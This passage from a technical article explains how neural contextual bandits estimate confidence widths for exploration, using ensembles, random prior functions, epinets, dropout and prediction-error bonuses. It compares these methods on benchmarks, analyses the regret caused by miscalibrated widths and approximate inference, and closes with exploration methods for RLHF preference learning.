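(starting value + sum of rewards) / (n + 1)

The members saw the same rewards, so their estimates differ only because of their starting values, and the variance among them is 1/(n + 1)². If the reward noise has a variance of 1, the sampling variance of each estimate is n/(n + 1)². After nine trials, the standard deviation is 0.1 among the members and 0.3 from sampling, so a learner that relies on the spread among members would explore too little. If the penalty instead grows with the number of examples, as in the NTK formula, the spread levels off above zero and the learner explores too much.

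A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on different data, so the spread of their predictions includes sampling uncertainty. In an online setting, Riquelme and colleagues add each new trial to each member's data with a fixed probability, such as 80%. But resampling cannot produce rewards that never occurred. In the earlier example, an option that pays €1 with probability 0.9 happens to pay nothing on its first trial. If the members learn only from its rewards, they all predict zero, so the width is zero and the learner stops choosing the option, as it would under the greedy rule.

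### Adding a fixed random function

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer's remedy is to make each member of the ensemble the sum of two networks, one that learns and one with random weights that never change. Training adjusts the learning network so that the sum fits the data. Where there are many trials, the learning network cancels out the random function and the members agree. Where there are none, the random functions still differ, so the members disagree even if every reward so far has been zero.

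Each member also trains on its own noisy version of the rewards. In the single-option example, with a fixed random value in place of the starting value, the variance among members becomes

1/(n + 1)² + n/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1)

The first term comes from the random functions and the second from the noise added to the rewards. These are exactly the two parts of the LinUCB width. Osband and colleagues' 2018 paper proves this equivalence for linear models with normally distributed noise, where each member is an exact draw from the distribution Thompson sampling needs. For neural networks, the match is only approximate, and engineers must choose the size of the random functions by hand.

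The same paper shows why dropout is a poor source of confidence width. If every example in the dataset appears a thousand times instead of once, the best weights for training with dropout stay the same, and so does the spread of predictions, even though a thousand trials should give a narrower width than one.

Unlike the networks in an ordinary deep ensemble, those of Sun and colleagues all start from the same initial weights, and each adds its own random noise to the rewards and keeps that noise for the rest of the run. The spread of the networks' predictions then imitates sampling uncertainty. It is zero before any trials, and the method begins by trying every option once.

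They proved a regret bound of about d̃√(d̃T) for a fixed set of options, in which case d̃ does not grow with T. This is worse than the bound for NeuralUCB by a factor of √d̃. The theory requires the number of networks to grow in proportion to K ln T, which is about 460 for their K = 50 options and T = 10,000 trials, but they used ten networks. It also requires adding more noise than the rewards already contain, but they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to rewards whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. Their regret was still competitive with NeuralUCB's, and choosing an option took far less compute.

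### One network that produces many samples

An epistemic neural network produces the variety of an ensemble with a small add-on, called an epinet, like the one that *Epistemic Neural Networks* describes for ImageNet. Zhu and Van Roy (2023), in *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems*, use the form

output = f(x) + [a(x, z) + p(x, z)] · z

where f is the main network, z is a short list of random numbers, a is a small network that learns and p is a small network with fixed random weights. Each value of z gives a different prediction, like a different member of an ensemble. To explore, the learner draws one z, calculates the output for every option and chooses the highest. Training the add-on does not change the main network's features.

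Training makes a cancel p at inputs with data for every z, so predictions for different z differ mainly where data are missing. The published algorithm trains every z on the same rewards without added noise. In the single-option example, only the 1/(n + 1)² term then remains, so the spread would fall too quickly once there are some data. The real network could behave differently, since training on small batches also adds randomness.

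### Using a prediction error as the width

Another method, random network distillation, trains a second network to copy the output of a fixed random network r on the inputs seen so far. The copy is accurate near past inputs and poor elsewhere, so its squared error can serve as the bonus. For a very wide copy that starts at zero, the error follows the NTK formula for training noise, with r in place of the initial function s. The error therefore behaves like the disagreement between seeds, and computing it requires training one extra network. The bonus depends only on which inputs the learner has seen, not on the rewards, so, like counts, it can reward novelty unrelated to the task.

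Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Deep Bandits Show-Off*, use the error in predicting the rewards themselves:

score = f(x) + √(e² · ln t / nᵢ)

Here e² is the average squared error of the network's past predictions for option i, and nᵢ is the number of trials of that option. Past errors stay fixed as the network learns, so updating the average takes almost no compute. If an article's average squared error is 0.09 and the site has shown it 100 times in 1,000 trials, the width is about 0.08.

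Unlike the other methods, this one responds to shared error, because a wrong prediction raises e² even if every training run would make the same error. But e² also includes the randomness of the rewards, and dividing by nᵢ shrinks the width even if the shared error stays the same. The width is also the same for every visitor, so a visitor unlike all earlier ones gets no extra exploration. The count nᵢ works only because the same options keep returning.

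Zhu and Rigotti proved that the rule achieves logarithmic regret in ordinary bandit problems. For linear rewards, its squared width tracks the prediction error if no input is much more unusual than the rest. The rule ranked above the neural methods that Riquelme and colleagues had tested on the same benchmarks.

The table applies each method to the single-option example, with a noise variance of 1, and leaves out multipliers such as γ and ln t.

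| Source of the width | What it measures | Squared width after n trials | Networks to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB, last-layer linear model | Sampling uncertainty and untried directions | 1/(n + 1) | 1 |
| Seed ensemble | Training noise | 1/(n + 1)² | Several |
| Bootstrap ensemble | Sampling uncertainty, plus training noise if seeds differ | Variance of the past rewards ÷ n | Several |
| Random functions and noisy rewards | Sampling uncertainty and lack of data | 1/(n + 1) | Several |
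| Epinet without reward noise | Lack of data | 1/(n + 1)² | 1 |
| Error in copying a random network | Lack of data | 1/(n + 1)² | 2 |
| Dropout | Effect of switching off neurons | Does not shrink with repeated data | 1 |
| Past prediction errors | Reward noise and the network's own errors | Average squared error ÷ n | 1 |

### Early comparisons

In 2018, Riquelme and colleagues ran the first comparison of many of these methods, using Thompson sampling instead of UCB. Their networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and they ran each method 50 times. The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, for versions they had not tuned on any of the tasks.

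| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model on the raw inputs | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 |
| Network, greedy choice | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |
| Network with linear last layer | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 73.4 |
| Dropout | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 | 66.2 |
| Variational inference | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 |

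No method was best on every task. The linear model on the raw inputs had the best average rank of the versions tested, although it cannot represent some of these tasks well. Exact uncertainty estimates for a crude model often worked better than approximate estimates for a flexible one.

Variational inference did badly partly because it had too little training between choices. Riquelme and colleagues tested it on a linear model, where they could also solve the same approximation exactly, and found that the amount of training mattered far more than the approximation. An online learner has to act before its uncertainty estimates have settled, and in their experiments partly trained estimates could lead to catastrophic choices.

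The wheel bandit was designed to require a lot of exploration, since not all of the datasets did. Each input is a random point in a circle of radius 1. One option always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except near the edge of the circle, where one of them gives 50, depending on the quadrant. If the high reward is available only beyond a radius of 0.99, it is available for 2% of inputs. The experiments began by trying each option three times, and at that radius there is only about a 6% chance that any of these trials finds the high reward.

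The linear last layer was probably the best method on this task, with almost ten times less regret than the greedy network. Bootstrapped networks did little better than the greedy one. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that large rewards were so rare that the networks mostly agreed with one another, and the learner got stuck on the safe option. Resampling creates little disagreement when the data contain so few large rewards, and fixed random functions address this problem.

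### Recent comparisons

Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, compared neural methods on six datasets with five seeds each. Their version of NeuralUCB calculates the width from the last layer only. The Langevin method adds random noise to each training step, so that the weights wander among plausible settings. These are the total regrets over 10,000 trials (15,000 for Covertype), with standard deviations:

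| Dataset | Neural ε-greedy | Last-layer NeuralUCB | Langevin sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,658 ± 363 | 2,444 ± 160 | 2,457 ± 37 |
| Covertype | 4,629 ± 132 | 4,798 ± 102 | 7,594 ± 892 |
| Magic Telescope | 2,005 ± 54 | 2,112 ± 17 | 2,220 ± 41 |
| Mushroom | 154 ± 34 | 214 ± 127 | 351 ± 54 |
| Shuttle | 372 ± 426 | 2,981 ± 4,226 | 210 ± 49 |
| MNIST | 1,905 ± 379 | 1,719 ± 272 | 1,706 ± 554 |

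Choosing at random some of the time had lower regret than using the confidence width on four of the six datasets, though several differences are small compared with the spread between seeds. On Shuttle, the standard deviation of NeuralUCB's regret was larger than the average, which means at least one run went badly wrong. Anand and Liaw think the randomness of training already supplies a lot of exploration, so a little more is enough.

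This conflicts with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who found that NeuralUCB beat ε-greedy. They used gradients from the whole network and different settings, so the two studies tested slightly different algorithms. The tasks may matter more. When each example belongs to a class and the classes are fairly common, a few random choices are enough to learn which answers earn a reward. The wheel bandit is harder because high rewards are rare, and the choice of method made a large difference on that task.

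Random choices were less successful in a larger test by Zhu and Van Roy on a log of Microsoft's news recommendations. For each visit, the log records which of the displayed articles the reader clicked, so it is possible to score any choice among them. The learner made 375,000 recommendations in each of ten runs. These results are for a single type of network:

| Method | Click rate | Seconds per choice | Training time in seconds |
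|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 18.2% | 0.0008 | 0.13 |
| Linear last layer, UCB | 20.3% | 0.0062 | 0.15 |
| Ensemble with fixed random functions | 20.9% | 0.0008 | 0.93 |
| Epinet | 21.9% | 0.0012 | 0.16 |

The epinet gained about 5% over the ensemble with much less training time. The paper's own design, which gives the epinet richer features, reached 22.8%, but that figure also reflects a better network for predicting clicks. The full NeuralUCB was too large to run, because a network with a million weights would need a matrix of about 7.5 terabytes.

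With only a few dozen trials, simple widths have done better than neural ones. *MASPOB* (2026) describes a system that chooses prompts for groups of language-model agents within 50 evaluations. Over 45 rounds, the width from a linear model fell by 72%, while a neural width fell by 22%. Replacing the linear width with the neural one made the results worse. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026), a study of choosing workflows for such agents, likewise found that a neural prediction with a linear width on the raw features beat NeuralUCB.

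A slowly shrinking width can be correct, since a flexible network leaves more possibilities open after 45 trials than a linear model does. But a learner that will stop after 50 trials has too few left to investigate most of them. The linear model's width ignores them, which helps when the budget is small and the features are good. However, that width describes a different model from the one making the predictions, so it can be narrow where the network is badly wrong.

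## What happens when the confidence width is wrong?

A wrong confidence width can make the learner lose reward at a constant rate, however long it runs. This happens if the width stays too large for a poor option, or if it falls to nearly zero before the learner has enough data. Both cases are easy to work out for two options, where A pays €1 with probability 0.6 and B pays €1 with probability 0.5.

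Suppose B's bonus is stuck at 0.15, while A's shrinks normally. Once the averages are accurate, B's score is 0.65 and A's falls towards 0.60. The learner switches to B when A's bonus drops below 0.05, and each trial of B then loses 0.1 on average. If A's bonus follows the UCB1 formula, the growing ln t term occasionally brings the learner back to A, but only for about 11,000 trials in a million. Its regret is about 98,900, compared with at most about 1,100 for UCB1 with correct bonuses.

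The stuck bonus does lasting damage because it is larger than the 0.1 gap between the options. With a bonus of 0.08, B's score would be 0.58 and the learner would settle on A. If both bonuses were stuck at 0.15, they would cancel and the learner would behave like the greedy rule.

Now suppose the width is always zero. The learner knows from long experience that B pays 0.5 on average, and it tries A for the first time. With probability 0.4, A pays nothing, its average is 0, and the learner never tries it again. If A does pay, the learner keeps choosing it until its average falls below 0.5, which can still happen by chance. The probability that the learner ever abandons A is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, so the expected regret over a million trials is about 66,700. After abandoning A, the learner can't discover its mistake, because only more trials of A would reveal it.

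A width of the wrong size does less harm if it still shrinks as data accumulates. Doubling UCB1's width quadruples the upper bound on how often it tries a poor option, but regret still grows only logarithmically. Halving the width raises Hoeffding's limit on the probability that a confidence bound fails from t⁻⁴ to t⁻¹, and the proof of logarithmic regret no longer works. Auer et al. and Srinivas et al. found that narrower widths than the theory requires often do better in practice.

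### Widths that stay too large

Dropout can produce a bonus that never shrinks. In *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), Ian Osband criticised using dropout to measure uncertainty. He and his colleagues later gave the proof, described above, that duplicating the data leaves the spread of predictions unchanged.

For example, suppose a network predicts B's reward from one neuron and A's from ten, and dropout switches off each neuron 10% of the time. The weight that minimises the average squared error for B is 0.5, so the network predicts 0.5 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. With equal weights on A's ten neurons, the predictions are:

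| | Mean prediction | Standard deviation | Mean + 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Option B | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The learner chooses B, and more trials don't change this, because the best weights depend on the average reward, not the number of trials. The same network can also make the learner abandon A. If A has given no reward so far, its ten weights are all zero, so every prediction and the width are zero too.

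Osband and colleagues concede that their proof is somewhat contrived. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) offers a partial remedy by using gradient descent to learn the dropout rate from the data. Osband and colleagues say this improves the estimate in the long run, but with no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how close it gets to the exact answer.

A bonus can also stay too large if it measures the randomness of the rewards. Some reinforcement-learning methods train a network to predict the whole distribution of rewards instead of the average. Osband and colleagues compare such a distribution with beliefs about the average, using a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. With more tosses, beliefs about the coin's bias narrow around 0.5, but the predicted distribution of outcomes stays split between 0 and 1. If A paid €0.60 every time and B paid €1 half the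 time and nothing otherwise, the standard deviation of the outcomes would be €0 for A and €0.50 for B. A learner that used this standard deviation as its bonus would choose B for ever, even though A pays more on average.

Disagreement between seeds has the same effect if it levels off at a higher value for B than for A.

### Widths that fall too soon

When the members of an ensemble share an error, they disagree too little, so the confidence width is too small. Suppose every member predicts that evening visitors click on article A 4% of the time and article B 5% of the time. The prediction for B is correct, but the true rate for A is 6%. Because the members agree, the width is close to zero and the learner never shows A in the evening.

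Osband and colleagues tested a severe version of this problem with ensembles of 20 networks on grids of 5 to 60 rows. The learner falls one row per step and moves left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only reward comes from moving right at every step, so random exploration takes about 2^N attempts to find it on a grid of N rows. An ensemble trained on resampled data, whose members can all predict zero until they see a reward, beat random exploration but failed on large grids. An ensemble that also had fixed random functions solved the large grids.

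Gaussian processes can be overconfident too. *How Bayesian Should Bayesian Optimisation Be?* points out that learners usually fit the kernel's settings to past trials, then treat those settings as certain. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 0.25, one trial reduces the variance at another option from 1 to 0.8 if the similarity between the two options is 0.5, and to 0.35 if it is 0.9. If both similarities are equally plausible, the variance should be at least the average of the two variances, 0.58, but a learner that settles on 0.9 because it fits slightly better will use 0.35.

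### Does training noise belong in the width?

The case for leaving training noise out is that trials do not reliably reduce it. The learner could instead average over many seeds and use a width that describes the averaged prediction. The table takes the earlier estimates by Huang and colleagues for 16 input variables and 500 examples and extends them to larger datasets, assuming that the sampling variance falls as 1/n and the training noise stays constant:

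| Examples | Standard deviation of a five-network average | Standard deviation with unlimited networks | Spread among the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| 5,000 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.045 |
| 50,000 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.045 |

A learner that uses the spread of the ensemble members as its bonus would explore too much, increasingly so as the data grow. But the correct width for a five-network average also levels off, at 0.020, because a fifth of the variance from training noise remains. Keeping this remaining variance no larger than the sampling variance would take one network for every 100 examples, or 500 networks for 50,000 examples. For very wide networks, the noise-correcting predictor removes the training noise with two networks.

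The reason to keep training noise in the width is that predictions vary most across seeds where data are missing, which is where a learner needs to explore. In the earlier example with one training flat, the prediction for an unrelated flat had a standard deviation of €50 across seeds and zero across fresh labels. A width based only on sampling uncertainty would therefore give unfamiliar options no bonus. Dividing the seed variance by the number of networks doesn't solve this, because training 100 networks would shrink the unrelated flat's width to €5 without giving the learner any more data about it.

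The linear model suggests a way to combine the two positions. Its squared width includes sampling uncertainty and the whole variance among networks that start from different random predictions, not divided by the number of networks. This variance belongs in the width because trials remove it, and the width should exclude disagreement that remains however many trials the learner makes, such as disagreement caused by the order of the training examples or by a penalty that grows with the data.

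A learner could average the members' predictions, measure how much the members disagree where data are plentiful, and count only the disagreement above that level. If the variance among members is 0.0020 at inputs with plenty of data and 0.0100 at a new input, the excess is 0.0080, a standard deviation of about 0.09. The learner would still need to add the sampling uncertainty and the noise left in the average. The correction is rough because the remaining noise can differ between inputs.

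### How much error can the learner tolerate?

Bayesian learners choose options using a posterior, a probability distribution over the average rewards given the data so far. The exact posterior is usually too hard to compute for neural networks, so learners approximate it. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) studies how this approximation affects Thompson sampling.

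Phan and colleagues first simulated two options with normally distributed rewards that average 0.6 and 0.5. The learner initially expected 0.1 from the better option and 0.9 from the worse. Exact Thompson sampling mostly corrected this mistake within 100 trials. When they multiplied the standard deviation of the posterior by 4.5, the learner tried the worse option more often than it should have. When they multiplied it by 0.3, the learner mostly stayed with the worse option. Both changes led to higher regret than the exact posterior.

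They also proved that the regret can grow linearly even when the approximation is always close to the exact posterior. They measure closeness with the α-divergence. For an exact posterior with density p and an approximation with density q, it is

D_α(p, q) = (1 − ∫ p^α q^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α))

The α-divergence between the exact posterior p and its approximation q is zero when the two are identical. It approaches the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q as α approaches 1, and the KL divergence from q to p as α approaches 0. Limiting the divergence for large α prevents the approximation from ignoring possibilities that the exact posterior allows, and limiting it for small α prevents the approximation from giving weight to possibilities that the exact posterior rules out.

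Their proof constructs two kinds of bad approximation:

- **Exploring for ever.** The approximation divides the probability that A is better by a factor r and moves the rest to the cases where B is better. Its error, measured by the KL divergence from p to q, is at most ln r. An error of 0.1 allows r to be 1.105, and the learner then chooses B in at least 9.5% of trials, however much data it has. With a gap of 0.1, that is a regret of at least 9,500 over a million trials.
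- **Never exploring.** The approximation rules out the possibility that A is better. If the exact posterior gives B a 90% chance of being better, the KL divergence from q to p is only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. The learner always chooses B. Phan and colleagues assume that B's rewards carry no information about the difference between the options, so the 90% never changes and the error stays small.

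A little random exploration fixes the learner that never explores. Phan and colleagues proved that if this learner chooses at random on trial t with a probability such as 1/t, its average loss per trial goes to zero, even when the error is a large constant, as long as α is zero or less. At that rate, it makes only about 14 random choices in a million trials. Random exploration can't help the learner that explores forever, because that learner already has enough data and still chooses badly.

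In simulations with 50 options and 3,000 trials, about 250 forced random choices lowered the regret of a five-member ensemble and of a variational approximation. With two options, forced choices did not help the approximation that was 4.5 times too wide. Exact Thompson sampling did as well on this approximation's data as on its own, so the approximation had collected good data but made poor choices with it. The approximation that was too narrow did much better with data collected by exact Thompson sampling than with its own.

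*Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which Bayesian UCB achieves logarithmic regret despite constant inference errors. Bayesian UCB scores each option by a high quantile of its posterior. At trial t, the score is the value that the option's average reward has a 1/t chance of exceeding, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

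Let q be the approximation and p the exact posterior for one option. The result covers rewards of 0 or 1 and requires, for every option at every trial, that

D_α₁(q, p) ≤ ε for some α₁ > 1, and D_α₂(q, p) ≤ ε for some α₂ < 0

where ε can be any finite number. The approximation must also give some probability to every part of the range from 0 to 1. The learner then replaces the 1/t chance with 1/t^(1/a₂), where a₂ = α₂/(α₂ − 1), which makes the score higher. With a₁ = α₁/(α₁ − 1), the number of times it chooses a poor option is at most about a₁/a₂ times the Lai–Robbins limit in the long run.

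For α₁ = 2 and α₂ = −1, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = ½, so the learner uses a chance of 1/t² and the factor is 4. If two options give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, the limit on how often the learner tries the worse one rises from about 49 ln T to 196 ln T. The size of the error, ε, affects only terms that grow more slowly than ln T.

The two conditions work by limiting how far a quantile can move. With ε = 1 and these values of α, they give

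⅓ · (chance under q)² ≤ chance under p ≤ √3 · √(chance under q)

where both chances are that the average reward exceeds the same score. At trial 100, the original rule picks the score that has a 1% chance under q. The chance under p could then be as high as 17%, so the score may be far too low to count as an upper bound. The enhanced rule picks the score with a 0.01% chance under q, which limits the chance under p to 1.7%. The left side of the inequality keeps the chance under p above about 3 in a billion. If p is a normal distribution, the score is therefore between about 2.1 and 5.8 standard deviations above its mean. Since those standard deviations shrink as the learner collects data, so does the bonus.

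If p and q are normal with the same mean, the two divergences are finite only when the variance of q is between a₂ and a₁ times the variance of p, here between half and twice as large. Choosing α₁ closer to 1 and α₂ closer to 0 allows a wider range but increases the factor in the regret. A width that is wrong by a constant factor is therefore acceptable, but one that stops shrinking is not, because the exact variance keeps falling and the ratio of the two variances eventually leaves any fixed range. Shared error also breaks the conditions. If q's mean is off by 0.1 when the exact standard deviation is 0.01, the KL divergence is 50, and it grows in proportion to the number of trials.

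Huang and colleagues proved that meeting only one of the two conditions is not enough. For any α below 1 and any error limit, however small, there are approximations that make both the original and the enhanced rule choose the worse option at every trial after some point. This matters because common methods such as variational inference minimise a single divergence. These are worst cases, and with average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 and less extreme distortions of the posteriors, the enhanced rule consistently did better than Bayesian UCB and Thompson sampling over ten runs. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) extends the analysis to linear rewards.

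A learner can't check these conditions directly, since it would need the exact posterior that it could not compute in the first place.

### Tuning the multiplier

Most learners multiply their confidence width by a constant that someone chose by trial and error. In *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, Foldager, Jordahn et al. (2023) tested how much this constant matters in Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best option within a small number of trials that each take a lot of time or money. They measured regret at each trial as the difference between the best result so far and the best possible one, and added it up over all trials. A poor choice therefore only wastes a trial, whereas in a bandit problem it also adds regret according to how poor it is.

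They used 128 artificial functions and six problems of choosing the training settings of a machine-learning model. Each run began with ten random trials, followed by 90 that the learner chose. The bonus in their UCB rule is √β standard deviations. These are the total regrets on the tuning problems for different values of β, which Foldager and colleagues reported in a supplement:

| Model | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
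|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Gaussian process | 1.75 | 1.47 | 1.33 | 1.38 |
| Random forest (average of decision trees) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Small Bayesian network | 1.95 | 3.59 | 4.03 | 4.76 |

For the first three models, a multiplier of β = 1 was best, and the worst setting increased regret by 24% to 32%. The choice of model made a larger difference than the multiplier. The small Bayesian network, which used variational inference, always did better with a smaller bonus. This suggests that its uncertainty estimates were misleading.

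### Does better calibration reduce regret?

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, 90% of outcomes should fall below its 90th percentile. Foldager and colleagues measured calibration error as the average squared difference between the stated and actual percentages at 20 levels, using 5,000 test points. With UCB and β = 1, the results were:

| Model | Regret, artificial functions | Calibration error | Regret, tuning problems | Calibration error |
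|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 12.8 | 0.017 | 1.52 | 0.015 |
| Deep ensemble | 21.1 | 0.028 | 0.92 | 0.037 |
| Random forest | 31.2 | 0.025 | 1.10 | 0.016 |
| Small Bayesian network | 64.6 | 0.097 | 2.63 | 0.101 |
| Larger Bayesian network | 86.8 | 0.110 | 3.11 | 0.109 |

The larger Bayesian network did worse than random choice on both the artificial functions and the tuning problems, where random choice had regrets of about 67 and 2.7. The deep ensemble had the lowest regret on the tuning problems, although its calibration error was more than twice that of the Gaussian process. Its members differed only in their seeds, so this result supports using disagreement between seeds for exploration, at least over 90 trials.

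Across all models and selection rules, calibration error correlated positively with regret, at 0.28 on the artificial functions and 0.42 on the tuning problems. After controlling for the type of model, the correlations fell to −0.06 and −0.24. Much of the original correlation therefore came from the Bayesian networks, which were both badly calibrated and bad at finding good options.

Foldager and colleagues tested the effect of width by multiplying each model's standard deviations by constants from 0.0001 to 100. They used expected improvement, a rule that scores an option by how much it is likely to beat the best result so far. All the models were somewhat overconfident, so larger widths improved calibration. But larger widths also quickly increased regret for every model except the larger Bayesian network, while smaller widths did less harm and sometimes helped. The constant that gave the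 best calibration did not give the lowest regret.

This appears to conflict with the example in which a zero width makes the learner abandon the better option because the two settings differ. In the example, the loss builds up over a long run, whereas a learner with 90 trials has little time to make up for what it loses by exploring. Its options are also related, so trying one gives evidence about others. With extremely small or large widths, the models did behave more like random search.

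Recalibration, which adjusts the model's stated probabilities to match its past errors, did not help. On the tuning problems, it raised regret, averaged over the three selection rules, from 0.95 to 1.15 for the deep ensemble and from 1.60 to 1.84 for the Gaussian process. Foldager and colleagues attribute this to small samples. With 25 independent trials, the share of outcomes below a perfectly calibrated model's median has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten trials, such a model would have an expected calibration error of about 0.016, similar to the Gaussian process's actual error. Recalibrating on so few trials can therefore make a good model worse. The trials are also not independent, because the learner chose them.

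Foldager and colleagues still consider calibration important, because better-calibrated models generally had lower regret and changing the widths by a large factor did harm. They suggest that error on a large random test set may be the wrong measure, since a learner mainly needs accurate widths for the options that might be best.

Checking whether a width shrinks is easier than checking whether it has the right size. An engineer can duplicate every past trial, retrain and recalculate the widths. For a well-tried option, the LinUCB width falls by about 30%, while the width from dropout with a fixed rate stays the same.

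## How well does uncertainty-guided exploration work in practice?

The largest reported gain comes from training language models on preferences between responses, where one team reached the same quality with a tenth of the labels. Most other studies report gains of a few percent. The results differ partly because the teams compared their methods with different baselines.

### Learning from comparisons

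Developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works as a loop:

1. The language model writes several responses to a prompt.
2. A person compares two of them and picks the better one.
3. A reward model trains on these choices and learns to give each response a score.
4. The language model trains to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

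Offline training goes through the loop once, so people compare only responses from the initial model. Online training repeats the loop, so people compare new responses as the model improves.

Each prompt is a bandit problem in which the options are all the responses the model could write. The learner never sees a reward, though, only which of two responses won. Most researchers link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model:

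chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A response that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of the time. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these win rates, so comparisons can only measure differences between scores.

### A tenfold saving in labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) ran this loop at Google DeepMind with a Gemma language model of nine billion weights, using 200,000 prompts for training and another 1,000 for evaluation. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human choices, simulated the human raters. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a probability and used that probability to draw a choice at random.

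The learner's own reward model had one ordinary output layer, or head, for the score, plus an ensemble of 100 small heads. Each head in the ensemble combined a trained network with a fixed random one, as in the method of Osband and colleagues. Together they added well under 5% to the number of weights. For each prompt, the learner chose a comparison in three steps:

1. The language model wrote 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs.
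2. For each pair, every head in the ensemble calculated the chance that the rater would prefer one response to the other.
3. The learner sent the rater the pair for which these 100 chances had the largest variance.

Like BALD, the rule avoids pairs that are merely hard to judge, because the variance is zero when every head gives 50%. In one example, the task was to say whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" against "Neutral", and the pair with the smallest was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment."

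Unlike the UCB rule, this rule doesn't add the predicted reward, so it could select two poor responses. High scores affect the selection only indirectly, because training moves the language model towards high-scoring responses and so improves the 16 candidates. The heads all train on the same choices without added noise, so their spread probably leaves out most of the sampling uncertainty. That does less harm here than in a bandit with a bonus, because the learner only needs the spread to rank the 120 pairs.

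Asghari and colleagues measured the win rate, the average chance that the simulated rater prefers the trained model's response to the initial model's. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the exploring learner matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

This tenfold saving combines the effects of online training and exploration. To separate them, the team also ran an online learner that compared two of the 16 responses at random. They plot its win rate alongside the others and conclude that online learning and exploration each bring enormous gains, but they don't quantify either gain. The language model's training signal was the predicted chance that a response would win, minus one half. Earlier online methods with this kind of signal collapsed after a number of batches, which the team prevented by adding a small positive constant to the signal.

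The paper also reports a 1,000-fold gain, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each learner's win rates and projected that a million online labels would do as well as a billion offline ones, 5,000 times as many as any of their runs used. The projection is sensitive to the fitted curves. In it, a 50-fold increase in online labels, from 20,000 to a million, matches about a 5,000-fold increase in offline labels, or 50 to the power 2.2. If the power were 1.8, the gain at a million online labels would be about 230-fold.

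The tenfold result was measured, but with only one language model and one simulated rater. The same simulator supplied the labels and scored the outcome, and its choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, though people's choices may not. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

### Optimism without a confidence width

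Many developers skip the separate reward model. With the usual penalty, the best language model for a given set of scores has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ initial probability × e^(score/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Reading the formula backwards, each score equals β times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the initial one, plus a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to train the language model on the choices directly.

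DPO has no ensemble of heads whose disagreement could guide exploration. Three methods from May 2024 instead favour, among the many sets of scores that explain the observed choices about equally well, the set with the highest achievable reward. An upper confidence bound applies the same optimism to a single option, since it is the highest average reward that still fits the data.

The promised reward needs a zero point, because comparisons reveal only differences. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), fix the average score of responses from a chosen "calibration" model at zero. The promised reward then becomes

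−β × average of log(new probability / initial probability)

where the average is over responses from the calibration model. In practice, then, the bonus pushes down the probability of responses that the calibration model would write, which leaves more for the others. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO), Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) use the initial model for calibration, and their method changes a single line of DPO. The third method, SELM, comes from *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024).

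Xie and colleagues also proved that online DPO without a bonus can get stuck. In their example, there are two possible responses and the initial model almost never writes the better one. With constant probability, the learner stays well short of the best achievable reward for at least ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02 and 134,000 for β = 0.01. In an experiment they call preliminary, XPO matched versions of DPO without a bonus while using significantly less preference data.

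### When optimism compares the wrong pairs

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proved that an optimistic learner can also get stuck, using an example with three options. Option A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have 0. The initial model chooses each with equal probability, and the calibration model mostly chooses A. As in VPO, the learner draws both responses from its current model.

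There is a 4/9 chance that the first comparison doesn't include A. In that case, the learner has data on B against C but none on A. Because A is the zero point, the most optimistic scores that fit the data put A at the bottom and B or C at the top. Suppose the largest possible reward is 1 and β is 0.1. The updated model then chooses A at most once in about 22,000 draws, so the next comparison is almost certainly between B and C again. Li and Yan's result implies that, with probability at least 16%, the learner falls short by at least half a point in every round for about 11,000 rounds.

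The learner's uncertainty about B and C relative to A is justified, but the rule only collects comparisons between B and C, which can't reduce that uncertainty.

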